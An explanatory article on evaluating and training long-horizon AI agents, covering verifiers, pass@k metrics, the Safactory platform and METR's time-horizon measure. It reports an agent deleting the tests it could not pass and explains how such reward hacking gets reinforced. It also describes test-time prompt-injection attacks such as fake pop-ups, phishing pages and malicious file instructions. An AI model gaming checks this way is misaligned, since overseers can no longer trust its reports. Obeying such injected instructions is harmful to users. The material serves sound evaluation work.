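# Evaluating and continually improving long-horizon AI agents in real environments

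## Long-horizon agents and the loop of testing and improvement

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, reads the results and chooses its next action until it stops. A long-horizon agent does this for tens or thousands of tool calls on one task, in a live computer environment such as a code repository, a desktop or a website. Its developers have to find out how often it succeeds and what it does along the way, then use those findings to build a better version. Both testing and improvement use records of what the agent did in earlier attempts.

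### One run in a code repository

In one task from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent has to fix a bug that lets people log in with an empty password. The model first receives the bug report, a description of the tools it may call and standing instructions, all as text. It replies with a tool call, such as a search for the files that handle logins. A program runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends all of it back to the model, which makes its next call. After a few rounds, the model edits the login function and runs the tests. One test fails because the function still accepts a null password, meaning no value at all rather than an empty one. The model edits the function again and reruns the tests. They pass, and it stops.

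The *harness* is the program in the middle. It supplies the prompts, the tools, any memory and the rules for stopping, and in larger systems it starts sub-agents. The *environment* is what the agent acts on, here the repository, and its state changes as the agent works. A *run* (also called an episode, rollout or trial) is one attempt from start to stop, and its *trajectory* is the ordered record of everything that happened.

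Researchers define "agent" differently. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use it for the model plus the harness, while Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of some 1,500 papers, use it only for the part that chooses the actions. The choice of definition matters little, as long as one remembers that any test score measures the model and the harness together. Chen and colleagues found repeatedly in the literature that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness.

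A *verifier* then determines whether the run succeeded. It can be a test, a program or a judge, which may be a language model. In Anthropic's example of the login bug, one test submits an empty password and another submits a null one, and the program must reject both. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real bug reports on GitHub, also requires that the repair not break any test that passed before. Good verifiers check the environment rather than the agent's closing message. For example, if an agent reports that it has booked a flight, a good verifier checks whether the reservation exists in the database.

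Even checking the final state can miss a lot. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, a 2026 blog post on engineering agent evaluations, describes a patch that passes the tests, although the trajectory shows that the agent deleted those it could not pass.

The standard formal model of all this is a partially observable Markov decision process. At step t the environment is in a state sₜ, which consists of every file, process and database row. The agent never sees the whole state. It receives an observation oₜ, such as the contents of one file, and picks an action aₜ based on everything it has observed and done so far. The environment then moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the *transition*, and returns a new observation. A *reward* scores the result. In coding tasks it is often zero at every step until the end, when it is 1 if the verifier passes the run and 0 if not.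 In the login example, the null-password flaw was part of the state from the beginning, but the agent observed it only when it ran the tests.

Wang and colleagues usefully divide the task specification into an outcome that must hold at the end, conditions that must hold throughout, a set of authorised actions and a budget. An agent can reach the outcome and still break a condition or take an unauthorised action, as the test-deleting agent did.

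### Why length matters

Chen and colleagues distinguish the horizon of a task (how many actions it requires) from the context length of a model (how much text it can attend to at once) and the memory of a system (whether information survives into later steps or sessions). A model with a short context can complete a long task if its harness summarises as it goes. The number of steps in a run is an unreliable measure of the task because, as Wang and colleagues point out, repeated failures can stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty. They call a task long-horizon when its outcome depends materially on retaining state, maintaining dependencies or recovering over repeated interactions.

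In the simplest model of why long tasks are hard, each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p and one error ruins the task, so the chance of success is pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. At 99.9% per step, the probability is about 0.90.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the same formula for the task length at which success falls to a chosen rate s, which gives ln(s)/ln(p). For a 50% success rate, that length is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer, though it would look negligible on a test of short tasks.

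Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a human would need for the task. Doubling the length of the task then squares the success probability, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord now thinks the failure rate declines as a task goes on.

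Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the data behind both views, success rates plotted against task length, cannot show which is right. If each task has a constant failure rate, but the rate varies between tasks, the long tasks that agents complete will mostly be those with low rates. The curve for all tasks combined will then make risk appear to fall with time, even though it is constant within each task.

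Real agents depart from pⁿ in at least two ways. First, they can recover from errors. The agent in the login example made a wrong edit, saw a test fail and repaired the damage, but under pⁿ that run would count as a failure. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect of recovery with a small model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of irreversible failure. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs have avoided irreversible failure after 100 steps. If they recover with probability 0.25 per step, about 60% have. The rates are invented, so these results don't estimate any real agent's performance, but they suggest that noticing and undoing mistakes could matter as much as avoiding them.

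Errors are also correlated. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a deliberately repetitive task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common five-letter words, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Most models were near-perfect on the first turn, but when answering without intermediate reasoning, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

The researchers then rewrote the conversation history so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. With a fully correct history, the models still did somewhat worse at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text is one cause. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Because the researchers controlled that share, this is good evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones, at least on this task. But models that reason before answering hardly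 showed the effect, so it may be a smaller problem for current agents than for the models of 2025.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues report that edits by SWE-agent, an early coding agent, running on GPT-4, eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. A failed edit could make later failures more likely, or it could equally be that difficult edits fail first and keep failing. These figures can't separate the two explanations because difficulty wasn't assigned at random. Chen and colleagues treat independent compounding as a useful null model rather than a law, which seems right. Studies of long runs find errors that start early and surface late, a pattern the formula doesn't account for.

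### One success in k runs, or k successes

Run the same agent twice on the same bug and it will probably produce two different trajectories, and perhaps two different verdicts. Testers therefore repeat each task and report one of two numbers. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. For a single task with success probability p and independent runs,

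pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

With p = 0.8 and k = 5, pass@5 is 0.9997 and pass^5 is 0.33, so the same agent can look nearly infallible or quite unreliable depending on which metric its developer reports.

Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents whose users expect consistently good behaviour. Pass@k is arguably useful only if something can identify the successful run. Tests can do that for the login bug. But if the agent's job is to send refunds to customers, five attempts can send the same refund five times.

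Averages over a benchmark need more care because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent always solves half of the tasks and solves each of the others 60% of the time. Its average success rate is 0.8, but its pass^5 over the benchmark is (1 + 0.6⁵)/2, or about 0.54, rather than 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Such differences also appear in real data. Zhao relays a count by Nguyen and Fithian on data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task agents can finish. In 83% of cases, the repeated runs of one agent on one task all ended the same way, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

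Small samples mislead in the other direction. If an agent passes 8 of 10 runs on a task, the unbiased estimate of pass^5 is the share of all five-run subsets that contain only successes. That is 56 out of 252, or 0.22, rather than 0.8⁵, which is about 0.33.

### Five links

A *closed loop* of improvement has five steps: run the agent, record what it did, judge the record, change the agent, and test it again.

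The record has to hold much more than the final answer. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* proposes a minimum record that includes the tool call, observation, cost and change in the environment for every step, along with the versions of the model and the harness. If the record also includes a *snapshot*, a saved state of the environment and the context, engineers can restart from the middle of a run. They could go back to just before the faulty login edit, swap in a different model, and see whether it makes the same mistake.

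Judging an agent's steps gets harder as runs get longer. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well language models grade the individual steps of other agents. Their accuracy was 3.8 to 13.5 points lower on the longest quarter of trajectories than overall. Their success at locating the first error, which matters most for repairing an agent, dropped further, by 11 to 22 points.

Changing the agent can mean altering the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers learned in training, or keeping them fixed and altering the context and the harness. The context and harness include prompts, tools, memory files and *skills*, which are stored procedures that the harness loads when they are relevant. After the login run, one line might be added to the context telling the agent to test null values as well as empty ones. Changing the weights instead would involve training the model on many such runs until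 it did this without being told.

People can read a line of text given to a model and delete it if it does harm. They can also add text when only the provider can change the model's weights. But the model may not act on that text, and a mistaken note in a memory file can distort every later task that loads it. Knowledge stored in the weights doesn't have to be supplied again for each task, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* that it is difficult to audit or update precisely.

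*Reinforcement learning* is the usual way to update a model's weights using the results of runs. In a language-model agent, the weights determine the *policy*, the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action given what the agent has seen so far. The model attempts many tasks, a verifier scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the actions in higher-scoring runs become more probable.

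*On-policy data* are trajectories generated by the model version currently in training. They are valuable because they contain the mistakes this version makes. They are hard to collect when runs take hours, because the trainer may update the model several times before a run ends. A trajectory's *staleness* is the number of versions between the one that generated it and the one now in training.

The verifier used to decide whether a new version is fit for release can often supply the reward in training too. This saves work, but training then reinforces any behavior that passes the verifier's checks. An agent that earned its reward by deleting tests, for example, would become more likely to delete tests. This is called *reward hacking*, where an agent raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

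The last step in the loop, testing again, is difficult because scores are noisy. If an agent has an independent 0.8 chance of success on each of 100 tasks, its total score will have a standard deviation of about 4 points between rounds of testing, even if the agent hasn't changed. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* therefore advises developers to follow pass rates over batches of evaluations and not to block a code change because of one bad run. Developers also need to change one thing at a time, because if they change the model and the harness together, they can't tell how much each affected the score. Finally, they need a *regression suite*, a set of tasks the agent could already do, to catch cases where the agent can now repair a login function but can no longer run a database migration.

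Calling present practice "fragmented" means that separate tools handle these links and their records do not fit together. For the login bug, a test runner might store only a pass or a fail, while a monitoring service stores the tool calls under a different identifier. The training framework needs the exact text, the reward and the model version, which neither of the other tools kept together. Unless someone matches the records by hand, the failure never becomes a training example or a regression test. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* describes a more basic version of the same problem, with the tasks in a CSV file, the judge's prompts in a shared spreadsheet and the failures in Slack as screenshots. *Safactory* (2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, starts from much the same complaint about safety testing and describes a system that joins testing, data and training.

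## Safactory, a system that joins testing, data and training

Shanghai AI Laboratory built Safactory to run agents in simulated computers, store what they do and train models on the results. *Safactory*, the technical report describing the system, appeared in May 2026, although its suggested citation gives the year as 2025. The design covers every stage of the loop, but the laboratory tested the stages separately, and several of its tests support narrower claims than it makes.

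### Three gaps and five levels

The laboratory criticizes current practice in evaluation, data and training. Most safety evaluations still use fixed questions or single adversarial prompts, but an agent that handles all of these well may delete the wrong folder on its fortieth tool call. Many testing and training programs keep trajectories in memory or in temporary files, which makes them hard to search later or reuse for another model. Failures found in testing, such as the login bug, seldom become training data.

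To place existing tools, *Safactory* sorts safety evaluation into five levels:

- L1, question and answer: fixed, single-turn tests of a model's alignment, domain knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to defeat its safety training).
- L2, adversarial: people or programs generate new attacks as the test proceeds, a practice known as red teaming.
- L3, process: testers examine the whole interaction, including which tools the agent chose and how it recovered from errors.
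- L4, sandbox: the agent acts in an isolated but working environment, where testers can observe the consequences.
- L5, evolutionary: the tests adapt as the model's capabilities change.

The distinction between L3 and L4 is the most useful one here, because an L3 test can show that an agent issued a delete command, while an L4 test can show which files were deleted. The distinction between L2 and L3 is less clear, because the laboratory defines L2 by multi-turn attacks but then says that L2 tools test single turns.

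Its review of existing tools stops at L4. Safactory is supposed to improve on them by injecting attacks during a run and storing the results as reusable data. L5 would also require tests that change in response to the model, and the laboratory's own experiments mostly build on established benchmarks.

### Running many sandboxes at once

Testing long tasks repeatedly takes a lot of time. The laboratory estimates that OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works through external tools, needs about 20 minutes per task. Running 100 tasks five times each, one after another, would take about seven days. With 50 sandboxes in parallel and no overhead, it would take 3 hours and 20 minutes.

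Virtual desktops are slow to start, so Safactory starts a pool of sandboxes before any task needs them. Runs are asynchronous, meaning that when one ends, the scheduler starts another task without waiting for the rest of the batch. All requests to the language model pass through one gateway, which scales with demand and copies each exchange into storage while the agent keeps running. To connect a new agent, a developer writes three functions that reset, start and close it.

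Memory limits the size of the pool. On servers with Chinese-made Kunpeng chips, the laboratory runs the sandboxes in lightweight containers and keeps one copy of each memory page that several sandboxes share. It reports that these changes cut memory use by more than 80% and let six times as many sandboxes run in parallel.

The platform can also interfere with a run, for example by showing the agent a deceptive pop-up, sending it to a phishing page or putting a malicious instruction in a file. The user's request can still be harmless, and the test is whether the agent completes it without doing what the attacker wants.

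### Branching from a snapshot

Using full runs to study one dangerous moment is inefficient because each run has to repeat everything that led up to it. Safactory has a "backtracking sandbox" that saves snapshots of the agent's files and context in a tree, much as the version-control program Git does for code. After a risky action, the system can restore an earlier snapshot and let the agent continue from there several times.

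Suppose a task takes 50 steps and, in the state an agent has reached after step 40, there is a 5% chance that its next action will delete the wrong folder. If the system creates 20 independent branches from a snapshot of that state, the probability of seeing at least one deletion is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The test costs 40 shared steps plus 20 × 10 steps in the branches, or 240 in all. Twenty full runs would cost 1,000.

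But the branches measure the risk only after one *prefix*, the 40 steps that led to the snapshot. Full runs measure it over all the prefixes the agent tends to produce. If only a quarter of runs reach a state with that 5% risk and the others carry none, the risk per run is 1.25%, and 20 full runs would include at least one deletion with probability 0.22. A tester who took the 5% from the branches as the agent's overall risk would overstate it by a factor of four. If the snapshot had come from one of the safe prefixes, the branches would have shown no deletions.

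Branching is therefore better for finding how an agent can fail than for estimating how often it does. To estimate how often, the tester would have to take snapshots from many independent runs and weight the branches by how common each kind of prefix is. Any service the agent can affect also has to be inside the sandbox, because restoring a snapshot doesn't undo effects outside it, such as a sent email.

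How well branching works depends largely on when the snapshots are taken. *Safactory* says that the system takes them automatically at important points, such as before a potentially dangerous operation, but gives no rule for identifying these points. It also does not report how many failures branching found that ordinary runs missed.

### Capability and safety across environments

The laboratory compared models including Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.6V and Step-3 in several environments. It scored how often they completed tasks and how safely they behaved. The relation between the two scores varied by environment.

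On an Ubuntu desktop, the laboratory used tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, and RiOSWorld, a similar benchmark with added risks. Models that completed more of these tasks generally crossed more safety boundaries. On an Android phone emulator, the models that were better at the tasks also tended to resist injected attacks better. In simulated households, all the models did poorly on both task completion and safety. In OpenClaw, most completed a large share of the tasks, but their safety scores were low and close together.

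These results count against any simple rule that more capable agents are safer or more dangerous, but they are weak evidence for anything beyond that. With so few models, one unusual model can create or hide a correlation, and the scoring may also affect it. In the Android environment, a run earns a reward only if the agent completes the task without triggering an attack. If the reported success rate follows the same rule, falling for an attack lowers both the success and safety scores, which would produce some positive correlation by definition. On the desktop, the bias may run the other way, because a weak agent can look safe by getting stuck before it reaches the hazard.

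The laboratory also ran a text-only test in which attackers talked to the models over many turns, and some combinations of attacks succeeded even against the leading models. From the OpenClaw results, the laboratory concludes that safety training based on prompts and static questions transfers poorly to tool use. That is plausible, but the comparison mixes different tasks and safety scores, so it can't isolate the effect of the tools.

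### Storing and checking the data

Safactory stores the messages, observation, action, reward and environment state for each step of a run. The records share a common set of fields, called a *unified schema*, so one query can cover both phone and desktop runs, and nobody has to match records from separate tools.

*Safactory* describes storage for petabytes of such data, but according to the README in its code repository, the published program writes to a local SQLite database by default.

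The laboratory used the desktop environment to produce SATraj-OS, an open dataset of 10,496 trajectories with 158,196 steps in total. Some cover ordinary work in browsers, LibreOffice and code editors, while others involve phishing pages, malicious scripts or private information. The average trajectory has 15.07 steps, which is short for long-horizon work.

A program called DataElf then processes the data. Users say in ordinary language what they want, such as a safety audit or the best 50 samples, and DataElf plans the work and runs the necessary tools. If the existing tools aren't good enough, it can write a new one, which a person must approve before it is permanently added to the system.

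Its audit tool has 23 checkers for 13 kinds of problem in training data, including private information, jailbreak prompts, factual errors and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a trained model misbehave). Some checkers match patterns, such as the checksum of a bank card number. Others use a language model as a judge, run a trained classifier, or look for statistical oddities across the whole dataset. The laboratory assembled about 100 bad samples of each kind and measured *recall*, the share that the tool caught. Average recall was 80.46%, compared with 48.62% for DeepEval, the best of four baselines.

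This comparison favours DataElf. Three of the baselines are specialised safety models, and the average includes their failures on problems they weren't built to detect, such as swapped labels in preference data. On harmful content, which it was built to detect, LLaMA-Guard-3-8B caught 99%. DataElf's checkers also include a classifier based on LLaMA Guard and another that uses WildGuard, which is also a baseline, so the test partly compares DataElf with its own components.

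A more serious problem is that recall ignores false alarms. A tool that flagged every sample would score 100%. If each of 23 checkers wrongly flagged 2% of clean samples, independently of the others, together they would flag 37% of the clean data. The laboratory does not report the actual false-alarm rate, so a developer cannot tell how much good data the audit would reject.

The laboratory also tested how well DataElf selects training data. By default, DataElf scores each sample by combining two existing measures with equal weight: how much the instruction helps a model predict the response, and how clear and accurate the instruction and response are. It groups the samples by topic and takes the best from each group to avoid selecting many near-duplicates. The laboratory chose 9,000 of the 52,002 samples in Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on them.

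The resulting model had an average score of 98.7, compared with 18.1 for a model trained on the full set. The laboratory rescaled each benchmark so that the worst method scored 0 and the best 100, which makes the gap look larger than it is. On the GSM8K mathematics test, the default selection beat the runner-up by 66.7% to 62.6%. On AlpacaEval, it came slightly behind another method. The default selection seems a good way to choose single-turn examples, but the experiment didn't test whether the same selection score can be used to find useful 50-step trajectories.

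### Skills from past runs

The largest safety gain in *Safactory* came from changing only the context. DataElf condensed earlier trajectories into skills, which the harness added to Kimi K2.5's prompt. This raised the share of RiOSWorld runs in which the agent avoided every risk from 32.17% to 71.08%.

An agent can also avoid every risk by refusing the task or giving up early, and ruling this out requires knowing how often it finished. The laboratory lists completion among its metrics but doesn't report it for the agent with skills. So far it has verified only the overall safety rate, and it promises results for the subcategories later.

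It is also unclear whether the trajectories that supplied the skills came from the same tasks as the test. If they did, the agent may have received something close to the answers, and the gain could be much smaller on unfamiliar hazards. Other experiments have found that stored experience can make agents less safe, so a result from one model on one benchmark is not enough to show that these skills generally make agents safer.

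### Training while the agents run

Safactory can also change the weights, using *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). This is a form of reinforcement learning that compares each run with other runs on the same task. Many older methods train a second model to predict how well a run should go, whereas GRPO simply uses the group's average. For a group of G runs with rewards r₁, …, r_G, the *advantage* of run i is

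Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where std(r) is the standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose four attempts to fix the login bug earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed attempt −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

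If all four runs succeed or all four fail, there is no difference to learn from. This is a particular problem for hard, long tasks, because an agent that succeeds 5% of the time produces a mixed group of four only 19% of the time. Every action in a run also shares the same advantage. If the successful run included a harmful edit that the agent later repaired, training would reinforce that edit along with the repair. This is the problem of *credit assignment*, which tends to get worse as runs get longer.

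Safactory lets the agents collect runs while the trainer updates the model's weights. In the simplest training system, the agents collect a batch of runs and then wait for the update. Safactory puts finished trajectories into a buffer, and the trainer takes a batch once the buffer has enough complete groups. The trainer can't use an incomplete group because the advantage depends on every reward in the group. The software labels each trajectory with the model version that produced it. It also masks text that came from the environment, such as the contents of files, so that the model is trained only on its own outputs.

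A filter then removes trajectories that exceed a staleness limit. With a limit of 0, the trainer accepts only data from the current version, and with a limit of 1 it also accepts data from the previous version.

Long tasks make the limit hard to choose. Suppose the trainer produces a new version every ten minutes. A forty-minute run will be about four versions old when it ends, so a limit of 1 would exclude it but keep five-minute runs. The filter could therefore bias training towards short tasks and early failures. A looser limit would keep the long runs, but the model would then learn from actions it might no longer take.

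Safactory can supplement the reward with *on-policy distillation*. The model in training, known as the student, produces a trajectory. A teacher model then assigns its own probabilities to the tokens in it (the small pieces of text that a model generates one at a time). The training objective includes a penalty based on the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(π_S ‖ π_T) = Σₐ π_S(a) ln[π_S(a) / π_T(a)],

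where π_S(a) and π_T(a) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to a possible next token a.

Suppose there are only two options, deleting a file or asking the user first. The student assigns each a probability of 0.5, while the teacher assigns 0.1 to deleting and 0.9 to asking. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51, and it would be zero if the two models agreed. The penalty is high when the student often chooses something that the teacher would almost never choose.

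Distillation gives the student feedback on every token, instead of one reward for an entire run, and covers the situations that the student's own mistakes lead to. It requires access to the teacher's token probabilities, which providers of closed models may not offer. The laboratory treats distillation as optional and reports no results for it.

The Safactory paper reports one training experiment, which measures speed. The laboratory trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that handles images and text, for 300 steps on Geo3K, a set of geometry problems, with up to ten rounds of interaction per problem. It compared Safactory, at a staleness limit of 1, with the asynchronous mode of slime, the training framework that Safactory uses. Seven GPUs generated trajectories and one trained the model. During one training step, slime generated 512 trajectories and Safactory generated 1,278 on average. About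 half of slime's generating capacity sat idle because slime finished its batch and then waited for the trainer.

The extra trajectories did not make training faster, as the two systems took about the same time per step. In slime, a training batch contained 512 trajectories. If Safactory used the same batch size, it left about 60% of its output unused at each step, and most of that surplus would soon have become too stale to use. The laboratory doesn't say whether either model became better at geometry. Assigning fewer GPUs to generation might have been an easier way to avoid leaving them idle.

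The experiment also does not represent long tasks. The laboratory says the two systems perform almost identically when generating trajectories takes more computation than training on them. Agents that spend an hour in a virtual desktop are likely to be in that situation.

### How far the loop has run

No experiment in *Safactory* runs the whole loop. The skill experiment comes closest, since it uses past runs to change the prompt and then runs a new test. But it bypasses the training platform, and its retest omits task completion. The appendix adds only a breakdown of the data-selection results by benchmark and a sample trajectory in which an agent bookmarks a web page.

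According to a later result in the README of the *Safactory* repository, fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on SATraj-OS cut its unsafe rate on the OS-Harm benchmark from 31.33% to 3.33%, while its success rate on OSWorld rose from 14.40% to 22.16%. *OS-Harm* (Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues, 2025) has 150 desktop tasks covering deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection (malicious instructions in material the agent reads) and misbehaviour by the model itself.

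Most of the gain came from refusing misuse. The unsafe rate in that category fell from 69.33% to zero, which accounts for 23 of the 28 percentage points by which the average unsafe rate fell. Under prompt injection, the unsafe rate fell only from 10% to 8%, but the agent completed 54% of its legitimate tasks, up from 14%, so the training did more than teach it to refuse.

The README also says that Safactory is the first system to validate a "trustworthy scaling law" for agents. A scaling law describes how performance changes over a range of model sizes or amounts of data, so one fine-tuned model is not enough to establish one.

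Kang, Yin and colleagues provided better evidence in *Beyond Task Completion* (September 2026), where they used Safactory to collect data and train a desktop agent based on Qwen3.5-9B. Most of them work at the same laboratory. In their pipeline, language models write each task, its starting files and its verifier, which must give 0 to the starting state, 1 to a correct result and less than 1 to several near misses. For example, one spreadsheet task requires the agent to enter a formula and display the result to two decimal places. Doing only one of these earns 0.5.

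The pipeline then adds hazards to copies of the tasks. For a pop-up attack, it draws a fake dialog box over the screenshot and marks the run unsafe if the agent clicks inside it. The detector checks after every step, so an agent can't hide a triggered hazard by restoring the original state.

The training data consisted of 2,199 successful ordinary runs, 460 runs in which an agent recognised a hazard and still finished the task, and 81 refusals. Kang and colleagues call this dataset SATraj-OS, the same name as the dataset in the original report, which has about four times as many trajectories. Anyone comparing results needs to check which dataset the researchers used.

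They measured capability on OSWorld and safety on OS-BLIND, a benchmark of 300 tasks in which harmless instructions can lead to harm:

| Training of the Qwen3.5-9B agent | OSWorld success | OS-BLIND attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.80% | 5.00% |
| Ordinary successes | 49.03% | 6.70% |
| Ordinary successes and hazard runs | 53.19% | 13.00% |
| Ordinary successes and refusals | 48.48% | 67.70% |
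| All three | 49.72% | 66.30% |
| All three, then reinforcement learning | 54.17% | 64.30% |

Training for capability alone barely improved safety. The 81 refusals, 3% of the dataset, account for most of the later rise. As Kang and colleagues acknowledge, OS-BLIND scores safe completion, refusal and accidental failure the same, so the 66.30% isn't a rate of safe completion. The steady OSWorld scores show, however, that the agent hadn't begun refusing everything. Replacing the hazard runs with more refusals lowered OSWorld success to 43.21%, with almost no change in attacks avoided. This suggests that examples of working around a hazard help an agent remain useful.

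The reinforcement-learning stage is a closed loop, at least for capability. The agent attempted new tasks, verifiers scored its runs, GRPO updated the weights, and the researchers tested the result. For each update, they sampled four tasks and ran each eight times. They discarded groups with identical rewards and allowed a staleness of up to two. They omitted the division by the standard deviation, and they spread each run's advantage evenly over its steps so that long runs would not count for more than short ones. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, a successful run of 15 steps would get 0.75 in total, or 0.05 per step.

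The training objective also limited how far an update could move the model. Once a token in a successful run had become 10% more probable than when the agent generated it, raising its probability further did not improve the objective. This standard safeguard is more important when the data come from a slightly older version of the model.

Screenshots would quickly fill the context on long tasks, so in both training and testing the harness kept a list of all past actions but only the last five turns in detail and at most three recent screenshots. The runs were still fairly short, limited to 30 turns in reinforcement learning and 50 on OSWorld.

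After reinforcement learning, OSWorld success rose by 4.45 points and the share of attacks avoided fell by 2.00. The first score is based on 361 tasks and the second on 300, so each has a standard error of nearly 3 points, and chance could explain either change. A task-by-task comparison might give a clearer answer. Still, a small loss of safety would not be surprising, because the reward at this stage covered only task completion.

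The researchers did not complete the loop from testing back to training for safety. The safety examples were demonstrations and hand-picked refusals, and the trained agent's remaining failures were not used for another round of training. By contrast, *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) trains an agent on repairs of its own failures over several rounds and tests it on held-out tasks. *SafeEvolve* (2026) updates both the harness and the weights from the agent's own trajectories.

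The laboratory calls Safactory "a starting point rather than a finished solution". It wants more environments and more realistic ones, and it considers the automatic judgement of safety and usefulness on long tasks unsolved. It also says that turning trajectories into stable training gains remains difficult when data are stale and credit is hard to assign, which comes close to admitting that the last part of the loop is unproven. It does not mention some smaller gaps, such as the audit tool's false alarms and the completion rate of the agent with skills, both of which it could measure with its existing software.

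## METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task agents can finish

A success rate depends on how hard the tasks are, so the agent that Kang and colleagues trained, which completed 54% of OSWorld, may be better or worse than an agent that completes 54% of another benchmark. METR tries to put agents on a common scale by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled humans. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, on this scale, that it has a 50% chance of completing.

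On 20 November 2026, METR updated these measurements with a new set of tasks called TH2. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the frontier horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold every year.

TH2 has much longer tasks than the earlier suites and some more open-ended ones. A few of these require judgement and give the agent no quick way to check its progress. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models graded philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models graded the arguments worse than humans did.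 It is unclear from this second-hand account how close the best designs came to being useful. One round of results also can't show how fast models are improving at such work, but a long horizon on checkable tasks evidently doesn't guarantee competence at it.

### From human times to a horizon

METR first has people with relevant expertise do each task and records how long they take. The length of the task, t, is the average time of those who succeed, or an estimate if nobody has finished it. An agent then attempts each task several times, and a program scores the attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original announcement, reported that human time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed, and the next step depends on this relationship.

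The next step is to fit a curve to the successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(b · log₂(h/t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here h is the 50% horizon, because when the task length t equals h, log₂(h/t) is zero and σ(0) is 0.5. The slope b sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from eight hours to sixteen. Fitting the model means finding the values of h and b that make the observed results most probable.

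Suppose the fit gives h = 4 hours and b = 0.6. The agent should then complete 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of sixteen-hour tasks. To find its 80% horizon, set the curve to 0.8 and solve for t:

0.6 · log₂(h/t) = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.386, so log₂(h/t) ≈ 2.31 and t ≈ 4 hours / 4.96 ≈ 48 minutes.

So an agent with a "four-hour" time horizon is reliable, in this fairly weak sense, only on tasks of up to 48 minutes. For a 99% success rate, the same curve gives a time horizon of 71 seconds.

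The measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can be larger than Ord's model of a constant failure rate predicts. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's first results for Opus 4.5, which were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, implying a slope of only about 0.4. Under Ord's model, the 80% horizon would have been about a third as long as the 50% horizon, or roughly an hour and a half. For Opus 4.5 at least, success declined more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate allows, with more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones.

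The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he grants that an 80% version of METR's graph has the same general shape, but points out that there are no data at 95% or 99%. This is a fair complaint about what people infer from the graph, but METR would have difficulty fixing it because results at those success rates would depend heavily on flaws in the tasks. If 2% of the verifiers wrongly rejected correct work, no agent could reach 99% on tasks of any length.

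A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. The agent may finish such a task in ten minutes, or run all night and fail. The horizon also can't be used in place of pass^k, because the agent may solve some four-hour tasks every time and others never.

### How the older suites ran out of long tasks

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) uses METR's figures to trace the earlier history. GPT-3.5 could complete tasks of about 30 seconds, and GPT-4, from March 2023, could complete tasks of 4 minutes. The figure rose to 40 minutes with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours with GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which was twice the estimate for a model released two months earlier.

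But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't to estimate the model's time horizon. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there were few left that could set an upper limit.

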